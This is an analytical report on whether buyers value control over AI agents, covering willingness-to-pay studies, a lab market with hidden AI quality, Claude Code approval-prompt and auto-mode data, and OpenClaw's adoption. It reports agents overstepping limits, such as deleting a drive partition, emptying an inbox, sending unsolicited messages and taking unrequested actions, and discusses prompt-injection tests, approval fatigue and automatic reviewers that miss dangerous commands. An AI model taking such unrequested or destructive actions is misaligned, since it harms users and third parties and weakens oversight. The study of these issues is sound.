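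About 54 percent of people would pay to choose themselves rather than have a stranger choose, offering an average of 14 percent of the lottery's value. Another 27 percent would pay an average of 9 percent to have the stranger choose, and the remaining 19 percent would not pay for either. Across all three groups, the average premium for choosing was 5 percent, but the median was below 1 percent. The average halved when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, so part of the premium seems to come from disliking another person deciding. It isn't obvious whether people would regard an AI agent as more like the stranger or the coin.

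These premiums are small for a seller of agents because they are percentages of what a decision is worth, and most errands are not worth much. If checking the basket saves a shopper $2 a month in wrong purchases, a premium at the top of Korting's range adds 64 cents. In the earlier invented example, the friction from prompts cost her $2.50. And if some agent users are like the 27 percent who pay to avoid choosing, they would pay more for an agent that asks less, even if they fully understood what they were giving up. A setting that lets each customer decide how often the agent asks would suit both groups better than a single design.

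### Slight control and too many features

Sellers may not need to offer much control to satisfy the demand for it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants predicted students' scores on a standardized test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model that was more accurate than they were but visibly imperfect. Among those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 percent chose the model, compared with about three-quarters of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points.

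In a second experiment, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment and found that it hardly affected participants' choices. About 70 percent chose the model whether they could move its predictions by 10 points, 5 points or only 2, compared with 47 percent of those who could not move them at all.

This is encouraging for sellers who worry that control is expensive, because a single well-placed approval step might win over most hesitant buyers. It is less encouraging for safety, because if buyers respond to the presence of a control and not to its extent, a token control sells as well as a thorough one, and sellers have little commercial reason to build the thorough one. In the forecasting task, allowing only a small adjustment was also the better design, since it kept people from spoiling good predictions. But for an agent that can empty an inbox, a stop button that works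 only some of the time is much worse than one that always works.

Buyers can also ask for more than they will enjoy using. Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust named this problem feature fatigue in a 2005 paper. They showed people digital media players with 7, 14 or 21 features. People expected the players with more features to be harder to use, yet 62 percent chose the one with 21. In a later experiment, 66 percent preferred the model with more features before using the players, but only 44 percent did afterward. In Thompson and colleagues' model of the seller's choice, winning the most first purchases takes more features than earning the most over a customer's lifetime.

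If feature fatigue applies to agents, a long page of permissions and approval settings will attract buyers and then annoy them. Most consumer agents are sold by subscription, so sellers depend on renewals and have reason to cut back whatever annoys customers. The comparison is imperfect because people had to operate the players' extra features, while a spending cap takes a minute to set and then needs no further attention. Approval prompts return with every task, so they are the control most likely to cause feature fatigue. They are also the control survey researchers ask about most.

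### From stated amounts to prices

No published study seems to put a price on a specific agent control, such as a spending cap or an undo function, in a real purchase. The closest is a choice experiment in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans for an AI assistant, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company used conversations to train its model, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar change in price.

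On this measure, people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. All three features limit the company rather than the agent, unlike an approval prompt or a spending cap. Avoiding sponsored answers is the closest of the three to controllability, because an agent that favors sponsors spends its user's money for the sponsors' benefit. The $6.46 figure suggests that, if they could identify one, some people would pay for an agent that works only for them.

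The order of the three privacy features is probably more reliable than their dollar values. It is hard to believe that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep reviewers out of their conversations when Wheeler's respondents offered a median of $5 for an agent to do a whole task in most areas. The samples differ, and one figure comes from choices between plans while the other comes from amounts that people typed in. A gap that large suggests the method strongly influences the answer.

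Hypothetical questions also leave out most of what makes control inconvenient to use or hard to buy. People answering a questionnaire can ask for approval prompts without being interrupted by them, which makes stated demand for control look higher than sales would be. The questionnaire also describes each option accurately and side by side, whereas real buyers face the gaps in safety information that the AI Agent Index recorded. Weak sales therefore would not prove that buyers don't want control.

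Stated preferences are more useful for learning which tasks people want to supervise and how much people differ. The evidence on these points agrees fairly well. People want a say over large or personal decisions and care less about routine ones, and a sizable minority would rather not be asked. To learn what control is worth to buyers, a seller could offer new subscribers a spending cap or an undo guarantee at randomly varied prices, then check who bought it and who still had it switched on three months later. Some sellers have probably run tests like this, but none seems to have published the results.

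## A simulated market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to find out how people cope with a market for AI in which they can't tell good systems from bad. The researchers set the quality of every system themselves and watched what people chose. They hid each system's accuracy, which is a simpler quality than controllability, but no other experiment comes as close to a shopper's choice between two agents.

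### Ten systems and a badge

Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin lesion looked malignant, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For every decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, and participants learned at once whether the answer was right. The software refreshed the pool of systems after each decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

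Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 15 percent as the bad systems' error rate, but the paper's payoffs and results don't fit that.) The questions were yes-or-no, so the bad systems did far worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Bad systems made up 3 of the 10 systems in the low-density market, 6 in the medium-density one and 9 in the high-density one. Participants did not know which market they were in.

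With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they could also see each system's accuracy score from tests, which was either about 65 or about 90 percent, with the high score serving as a signal of quality. Full disclosure added the quality of the training data, which revealed which systems were bad. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only in the high-density market, with 30 people, compared with 50 in each of the other six groups.

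Every good system has the badge, and so do a third of the bad ones. A system without the badge must therefore be bad, but a system with it could be either. The bad systems with the badge do well in tests but badly in use, much as GPT-5.5 did well against fixed attack texts but not against an adaptive attacker.

In the medium market, 40 percent of systems are good and 60 percent are bad. The chance that a system with a badge is good is therefore

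0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3.

Delegating to a good system earns 27 coins on average (90 percent of 30) and delegating to a bad one earns 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people answering alone would be right 55 percent of the time and earn 16.5 coins. Those forgone coins are the price of delegating, since the AI itself is free. For someone who picks a system blindly, the expected gain is

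0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins.

For someone who picks a system with a badge, it is

2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins.

A buyer of average ability who cares only about coins should therefore never delegate without the badge and always delegate with it.

### The same amount of delegation, better aimed

The badge changed which systems people picked, but it had no measurable effect on how often they delegated in any of the three markets. With the badge and no-badge conditions combined, people delegated 60 percent of decisions in the low-density market, 48 percent in the medium-density market and 33 percent in the high-density market.

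| Market | Delegated to bad systems, no disclosure | Delegated to bad systems, partial disclosure | Bad systems among those with a badge | Coins gained from partial disclosure, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 36.4 |
| Medium density | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 23.8 |
| High density | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% | 8.0 (not significant) |

Nearly all of the gain came from people choosing good systems more often. In the medium market, the badge moved 22 percent of delegated decisions from bad systems to good ones, and each move was worth 22.5 coins. People delegated about 4.8 out of ten decisions, so the expected gain is 0.22 × 22.5 × 4.8, or about 24 coins, close to the measured gain of 23.8.

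Erlei and colleagues regard the 34.6 percent in the medium market as 15 points too high, because bad systems with a badge made up only 20 percent of the pool. That seems too harsh. Someone who always picks a system with a badge will still get a bad one a third of the time, so these participants used the badge about as well as anyone could. In the high-density market they fell somewhat short of what the badge allowed, although they inspected more systems before choosing. (In the low-density market they did better than random picking among badged systems would have done, for no obvious reason.)

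The results look less encouraging from the seller's side. If nearly everyone who delegated in the medium market picked a system with a badge, as seems likely from the numbers, each of the six systems with a badge got about a sixth of the business. Two of those six were bad, and they gained as much from the badge as the good ones did. As with a token stop button, a seller who can get the badge for a bad system has no reason to pay to make it better.

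Participants rewarded real quality much more strongly under full disclosure. The single good system in the high-density market received 92 percent of delegated decisions, compared with 8 percent under no disclosure, and participants earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions. They delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten. This cost them about 147 coins each, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating.

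Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations for why people keep decisions that would earn them more if delegated. A wish for control is probably not enough by itself. Someone who keeps a decision worth 27 coins if delegated and 16.5 if not gives up 39 percent of its value, more than the premiums for control measured by Korting and by Freundt and colleagues.

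Participants learned little from experience. Without disclosure, people in the low-density market overestimated the number of bad systems, people in the other two markets underestimated it, and neither error shrank much over the session. They could have learned from their results, since after ten delegated decisions a typical participant would have seen about seven right answers in the low-density market and about two in the high-density one. Delegation rose slightly over time in the low-density market and fell slightly in the high-density one, in both cases by much less than it should have.

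### Failures that nobody notices

Learning was easy in this market because the bad systems failed most of the time and participants found out immediately. But an agent's control failures are rare, and according to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learn from experience consistently choose as if they underweight events with less than a 20 percent chance.

Users may also overlook failures in work they can see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Some defects were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or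 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people. If it holds for agents in general, a bad experience will raise a user's interest in control only for a short time.

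How much users notice also depends on what the seller builds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned record of its actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent operates a computer through its screen and bypasses the user, manipulative defaults and hidden terms are more likely to go unnoticed. This gives sellers a reason not to provide clear logs, because a clear log shows customers more of the agent's mistakes, and a rival whose agent works silently may get a better reputation with the same error rate.

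Control also differs from accuracy because it can make a system slower to use, as approval prompts do. The good systems in the experiment were better in every respect and no more trouble to use, so anyone who recognized one had reason to choose it. Bad systems harmed only the participant, so the experiment can't show how buyers treat harm to other people. Erlei and colleagues warn that if the hidden quality were something like safety, users might underestimate the risks even under full disclosure.

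### When sellers can respond

The sellers in this market were entries in a list, so they could not change their prices, improve their systems or game the badge. Two other experiments give an idea of what happens when sellers can react.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied a market for a credence good. Each buyer had either a big problem or a small one and didn't know which. The seller knew, and chose between an expensive treatment that solved either problem and a cheap one that solved only the small problem. Buyers could also stay out of the market. The AI seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instructed to maximize its own payoff. With no rules, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50 percent approached an AI seller.

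Erlei then tested two rules. The first let buyers verify which treatment they had received, much as a user can check a log of an agent's actions. It didn't help human sellers, and it helped AI sellers only in a version where the model had data from human markets. The second rule, liability, required sellers to solve the buyer's problem and raised participation to 77–80 percent for both kinds of seller. Liability worked even though buyers still couldn't judge what they needed, so it is promising for control failures that users never see.

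Disclosing the seller's intentions also helped. In a further treatment, human sellers could delegate to the AI and choose its objective. With no other rules in place, 80 percent of buyers entered the market when they could see that objective, compared with 66 percent when they could not. The share of sellers who picked a purely self-interested AI fell from 53 percent without disclosure to 11 percent with it. But sellers earned the most when every AI was self-interested and buyers were not told so, so sellers as a group have little reason to volunteer the information.

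Sellers may even prefer an unreliable badge. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of competing sellers decided whether to buy certification and what price to charge. If certification is accurate and both products are equally good, buyers see no difference and competition drives the price down. If certification errors make one product look 10 coins better, its seller can charge up to 10 coins more. In theory, this benefits sellers only if buyers particularly dislike disappointment, because the errors also hide real differences in quality. In the laboratory, sellers earned more with noisy certification, especially when their products were of similar quality. So an industry that designs its own badge for controllable agents can't be relied on to make it accurate.

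### A version with control as the hidden quality

No published experiment seems to have tested controllability in this way, but Erlei and colleagues' design could do so with a few changes. Participants would delegate shopping errands to agents that are all equally good at finding products. Careless agents would make a mistake costing 150 coins on 5 percent of errands, and controllable agents on 1 percent, so control would save an average of 6 coins per errand. Approval prompts would take up 2 coins' worth of the participant's time per errand, leaving a net benefit of 4 coins.

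Half of the mistakes would stay hidden until the final payment. After 30 errands, 47 percent of people who had used only a careless agent would have seen no mistake, compared with 86 percent of those who had used only a controllable one. Participants should be free to keep the same agent, as subscribers do. Some could also get a free trial, similar to the sampling paradigm in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, in which people explore the options without cost before making a final choice. They would learn little from a trial of ten errands, since 78 percent of those trying a careless agent would see no mistake.

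Disclosure would again have three levels. One group would see only the agents' names. Another would see a list of visible controls, such as a stop button. Every controllable agent has these controls, and a third of the careless agents have versions that don't work. The last group would see each agent's true rate of mistakes. If business moves to the controllable agents only in this last group, hidden quality was the obstacle.

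Two further changes would test the other explanations. Raising the cost of the prompts from 2 coins to 8 makes the careless agent the better buy, so informed participants who still choose the controllable one must value control for its own sake or dislike risk. Charging the 150-coin loss to another participant would show how much of the demand for control remains when someone else pays.

The most useful addition would be human sellers who set their own prices and choose between a working stop button and a cheaper one that only looks as if it works. Some sellers would be liable for their agents' mistakes. The number of working buttons sellers build, with and without liability, would directly measure whether the market rewards control.

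## How users of Claude Code treated approval prompts

The best public record of how people treat a visible control in regular use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Its users are mostly programmers, who understand what they are approving better than most shoppers would. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which can see what its customers do but also has a product to sell.

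### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users used automatic approval more as they gained experience, but also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. New users interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and experienced users in about 9 percent.

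Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise because people replace one kind of supervision with another. Someone who approves each action can prevent a mistake by saying no, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once users turn the prompts off, interrupting is their main way to intervene.

The swap is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with prompts on and another with prompts off, and experience changes only how often they turn the prompts off. To produce the observed rise, they would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns without prompts and only 1 percent of turns with them:

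0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5

0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9

A gap that wide is hard to believe. Experienced users probably interrupt more in either mode, perhaps because they take on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

Users mostly interrupted Claude for reasons other than averting damage. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder interpreted the same data less favorably than Anthropic did, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption.

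### Approval without attention

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command.

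A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99 percent of the requests it examines. Testing whether users are paying attention requires slipping in a request that they ought to refuse.

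Anthropic tested responses to approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.) The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. An automatic check, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

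The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, rejecting about 17 percent of those that came early but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this approval fatigue, and phone users had already shown a similar pattern with app permissions.

The testers were not working on their own projects. A bad command could not destroy their database or get them fired, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what real users catch. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

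People can review prompts much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60 percent of those seven. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas programmers see far more prompts, many of them a line of code and almost all harmless.

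Programmers' own accounts fit the fatigue explanation, though they present the programmers favorably. In a survey of 115 software practitioners (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 34 percent of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approved by default. But 70 percent also said they paid close attention to permissions.

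Evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

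In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions. Anthropic conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but asked for more independent confirmation, noting that the check let through 11 percent of dangerous commands in the larger study.

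### A default that stopped asking

Anthropic had released the automatic check in March 2026 as an option called auto mode. A second AI model reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

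On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time invitation to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would make the same change the following week. This extended the change to people who use Claude for documents and errands, but the published safety data covered only Claude Code. Yan's participants were more like these users and caught far more than the testers did, so the advantage of an automatic check may be smaller for these users.

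The time that approval prompts take gives users an obvious reason to drop them. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At 100 prompts a day, a plausible number for a busy programmer, that comes to 13 minutes, not counting the time the agent waits for an answer. If one command in 5,000 would do real damage, a user who reads every prompt and stops every dangerous command spends about 11 hours on prompts for each accident prevented. A user who stops only 5 percent of dangerous commands, like the testers late in a session, spends about 220 hours, which is too long to be worthwhile for a project with a decent backup.

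Users accepted drawbacks, mainly greater risk, to avoid a visible control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed in 80 of them. It attributes this to users facing hundreds of prompts per session. Some users also spent a little more money or usage allowance on an agent that asked less often, because auto mode's check uses extra computing and Anthropic charged for it until August.

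In exchange, users got a control that is, on Anthropic's evidence, more effective, and that they notice only when it blocks something. At Gusto, a business software company, it did so in roughly 10 percent of sessions, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site. Users can't count the dangerous actions it misses, so most would be slow to notice if a seller replaced a good control with a cheaper and worse one.

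Users' sense of control is also a poor guide to how much overreach they stop. Yan compared approval of every action with two alternatives. In one, a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to the user. In the other, users wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. People stopped about 60 percent of the overreach when asked to approve every action, 54 percent with the model's help and 40 percent with their own rules, but they reported about the same high level of control in all three.

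Each design was weakest when a person had to answer a prompt. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to users, who approved them 46 percent of the time. People who wrote their own rules set 114 of 140 to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Auto mode avoids much of this problem by blocking first and asking only sometimes.

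### Control, friction or plans

This record could mean that users don't want control, since they had it by default and a quarter of sessions began without it. If that were the full explanation, sellers of controllable agents would have little reason for optimism.

But the same people ask for other kinds of control. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69 percent interrupt, redirect or stop their agents, 58 percent want lasting records of what an agent did, and 56 percent want finer limits on what it can reach. Twenty-two percent refuse to give blanket permission. They complain about the clicking. One said that approving everything defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

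Auto mode could have shown whether users dislike the friction of approval prompts or control itself. It removes most of the friction but keeps a check, so users who dislike only the friction should switch to it, while those who reject control should keep running without checks. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions that still run without checks, and since August the default would make that figure hard to interpret anyway, because many people keep whatever setting they start with. The stories Vorwerck collected suggest that users dislike the friction, though the seller chose which stories to include. In one, a cloud engineer at Gusto chose auto mode to get the pace of working without prompts but avoid the exposure.

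Another interpretation is that people prefer to supervise plans rather than individual requests. Claude Code can propose a plan and wait for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Plans are also easier to judge, because the user knows better than anyone what the job is for. This preference resembles that of the survey respondents who would hand over the work but keep the final say.

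The 39 percent figure should be discounted somewhat. Users ordinarily ask for a revision by rejecting the plan, so many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. Some users also asked to see a plan, and they are more willing than most to read one. And a sensible plan can still contain a disastrous step. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive partition while clearing a cache, and a user reading the plan would presumably have seen only that the agent would clear the cache. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue, but approving a plan can't replace checking individual actions.

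Friction explains the most about how users behaved, including their blanket rules, their sessions without prompts and their continued demand for logs and limits. It also fits the plan figures, since one plan replaces many prompts. Some users surely would decline any control, but these data don't show how many. For a shopper choosing between two agents, the prompts were more trouble than they were worth, and a better design did more than a label could have. This evidence also makes it hard to defend a rule requiring approval of every action, though Anthropic, which argued against such rules in February, had a commercial interest in doing so.

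### Companies as buyers

When Anthropic changed the default in August, it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators had time to review the change. It promised to notify Enterprise administrators before switching them over. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organizations that use the settings for US health privacy law still start with manual approval, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains how administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

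Some companies wanted control enough to build their own tools for it. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated the approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too great a security and legal risk. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, one engineer wrote a tool that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic offered the same feature.

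Companies may buy more control than individuals partly because the administrator who requires approval doesn't have to click through the prompts, while the company pays if a database leaks. An individual subscriber bears both the nuisance and the risk, and feels the nuisance every day. If this explanation is right, companies will buy more control even when both groups understand it equally well, and may sometimes buy too much.

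Anthropic's product line follows this division. The company advertises its business offering as "Made to pass security review", and its *Claude enterprise solutions* lists audit logs, spending controls and role-based access. In 2026, Enterprise customers gained custom roles, restrictions on which models staff can use and scanning of third-party add-ons, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. They can also route every prompt and tool call through their own security server, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*. Over the same year, individual subscribers mostly got agents that could do more. Claude gained the ability to operate their computers in March, and US subscribers could link their bank accounts in November. Individual subscribers also got some controls, such as an editable list of what Claude remembers. Many of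 the business features restrict employees or data more than the agent itself, so the difference in controllability is smaller than it looks.

Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep manual control over some work. The Nuro engineer goes back to checking each review that Claude writes of a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A Gusto engineer checks every step by hand when he works on live systems. The first two accept extra steps when a mistake would affect someone else. That is encouraging, but they need their colleagues' good opinion and might take less care with strangers.

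### Advertising a rival's weaker results

Anthropic also cited security when promoting auto mode to ordinary subscribers. It paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex. In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic reported that no attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer.

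This gives buyers a comparison that few sellers of agents disclose, on an attribute buyers could never judge for themselves. It also suggests a way around the lack of disclosure that the AI Agent Index recorded, since when a company doesn't publish its own safety results, a competitor with better results has a reason to publish that company's.

The comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode than its place in the announcement suggests. Even without any checks, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the models themselves account for nearly all of the resistance. Codex's reviewer made a much larger difference, cutting successful attacks from 19.03 percent to 5.83 percent. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the agents under test. In the browsing experiment described earlier, adaptive attacks succeeded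 far more often than fixed ones, so a score of zero here is not much of a guarantee. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results appeared.

OpenAI was selling much the same combination. Trębacz and colleagues, who work there, describe the same user behavior as Anthropic does, from setting blanket rules to switching off every restriction. They report that Codex with automatic review stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, but caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Because both companies promise fewer interruptions and better protection together, it is impossible to tell from their success which one customers are paying for. Neither company has published sales figures that would separate the two.

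## The fast adoption of OpenClaw, an agent with broad access

Claude Code users who gave up approval prompts could get an automatic check instead. OpenClaw, the agent that emptied a Gmail inbox, doesn't make its users approve anything, yet it became one of the most talked-about agents of 2026. Its maker and outside experts warned people about it early on, so it is a good test of whether people neglect control only because nobody has told them the risks.

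Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a free weekend project. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the original name was too close to Claude, and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Users install it on their own computer, connect it to an AI model such as Claude or GPT, and send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. Anyone may read and change its code.

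### How fast it spread

Most accounts of OpenClaw's growth cite its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a free account can add. OpenClaw had more than 140,000 stars by 3 February 2026, according to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026), and about 247,000 by 2 March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 by 26 August and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. That is roughly 4,000 new stars a day in February and 800 a day over the next six months.

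Many people who star OpenClaw on GitHub never install it, and estimates of actual use vary widely. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within a few days, which is hard to reconcile with the 416,000 downloads in 30 days that Owen, in *OpenClaw's (Clawdbot) 150K Github Stars*, cites from one distribution service. *ASTELD* (2026) gives perhaps the most useful figure, about 500,000 running copies reachable from the internet in late March. One person can run several copies, and the count excludes copies kept off the open internet, so the number of users was probably in the hundreds of thousands. SpaceDaily reports that mistakes and breakdowns led many people to give up quickly, and neither stars nor past downloads fall much when people stop using the software.

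### What it could reach and who warned about it

OpenClaw gets full access to the computer it runs on, according to heise's *AI bot hype in China*. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 January that users can also connect it to other services to manage calendars, shop online, write emails and send messages. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares it with ChatGPT Agent, which asks before sending an email and refuses to make bank transfers. OpenClaw can send emails and make bank transfers without asking once its owner has granted the permissions. If the owner adds no stopping points, the agent is close to L5, the level at which the user only observes.

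Accounts differ on how exposed a new installation was. According to *ASTELD*, OpenClaw's control interface was meant to accept connections only from the owner's computer, but faulty setups, cloud hosting or the owner's choice opened it to the internet. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that China's national cybersecurity response team blamed weak default settings combined with high permissions. More than 30,000 of the copies reachable from the internet had material security risks, and outsiders could have taken over at least 15,000 using known flaws.

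Warnings started within days after OpenClaw went viral in late January. On 5 February, VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* reported that China's industry ministry had found users running it with inadequate security settings. A week later, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) quoted a Georgetown University researcher who thought the average user might want to stay away. In an email to CNBC that TechTarget quotes, Steinberger likewise described OpenClaw as a hobby project that needs careful configuration and is "not meant for non-technical users".

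Steinberger said most people should not use OpenClaw, a warning few makers give about their own product. The sellers in the AI Agent Index, by contrast, left most of their safety fields blank. Steinberger was giving the software away, so he had little to lose by being honest, and his warning doesn't seem to have slowed adoption much.

### What went wrong

The Gmail case was one of several. Another user gave the agent access to iMessage, and it sent hundreds of unsolicited messages, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). A student discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. In China, some users received unexpectedly large bills because the agent ran continuously, as OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) records.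 Trend Micro reports that faulty setups and unvetted add-ons exposed millions of records, including private messages and login details for other services. (Investors also lost money on a fake cryptocurrency named after the project, but that was a fraud by outsiders.)

These cases don't establish a failure rate. The best evidence on ordinary experience is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from the end of January to late April. Of the 44,767 posts that described a consequence of using it, only 1,026 (2.3 percent) were mainly about exposure to risk. In the posts the researchers read closely, people worried about the access they had granted but didn't describe damage they had suffered. Most users, then, had probably read about the danger but not experienced it.

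Some of the harm fell on people who hadn't installed OpenClaw, including the recipients of the unsolicited messages and many of the people whose messages and addresses were in the exposed records. Someone deciding whether to install OpenClaw has little reason to consider this harm.

### Why people installed it anyway

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a survey of 436 people who had used the agent. Their perceived risk averaged 3.18 on a five-point scale, and their intention to keep using it averaged 3.90. The risk score is barely above the midpoint, which is low for software that its own maker tells amateurs to avoid. Some users may have missed the warnings or assumed they applied to less skilled people. Even those who took the warnings seriously might not have known whether their own copy was one of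 the 30,000 with material risks.

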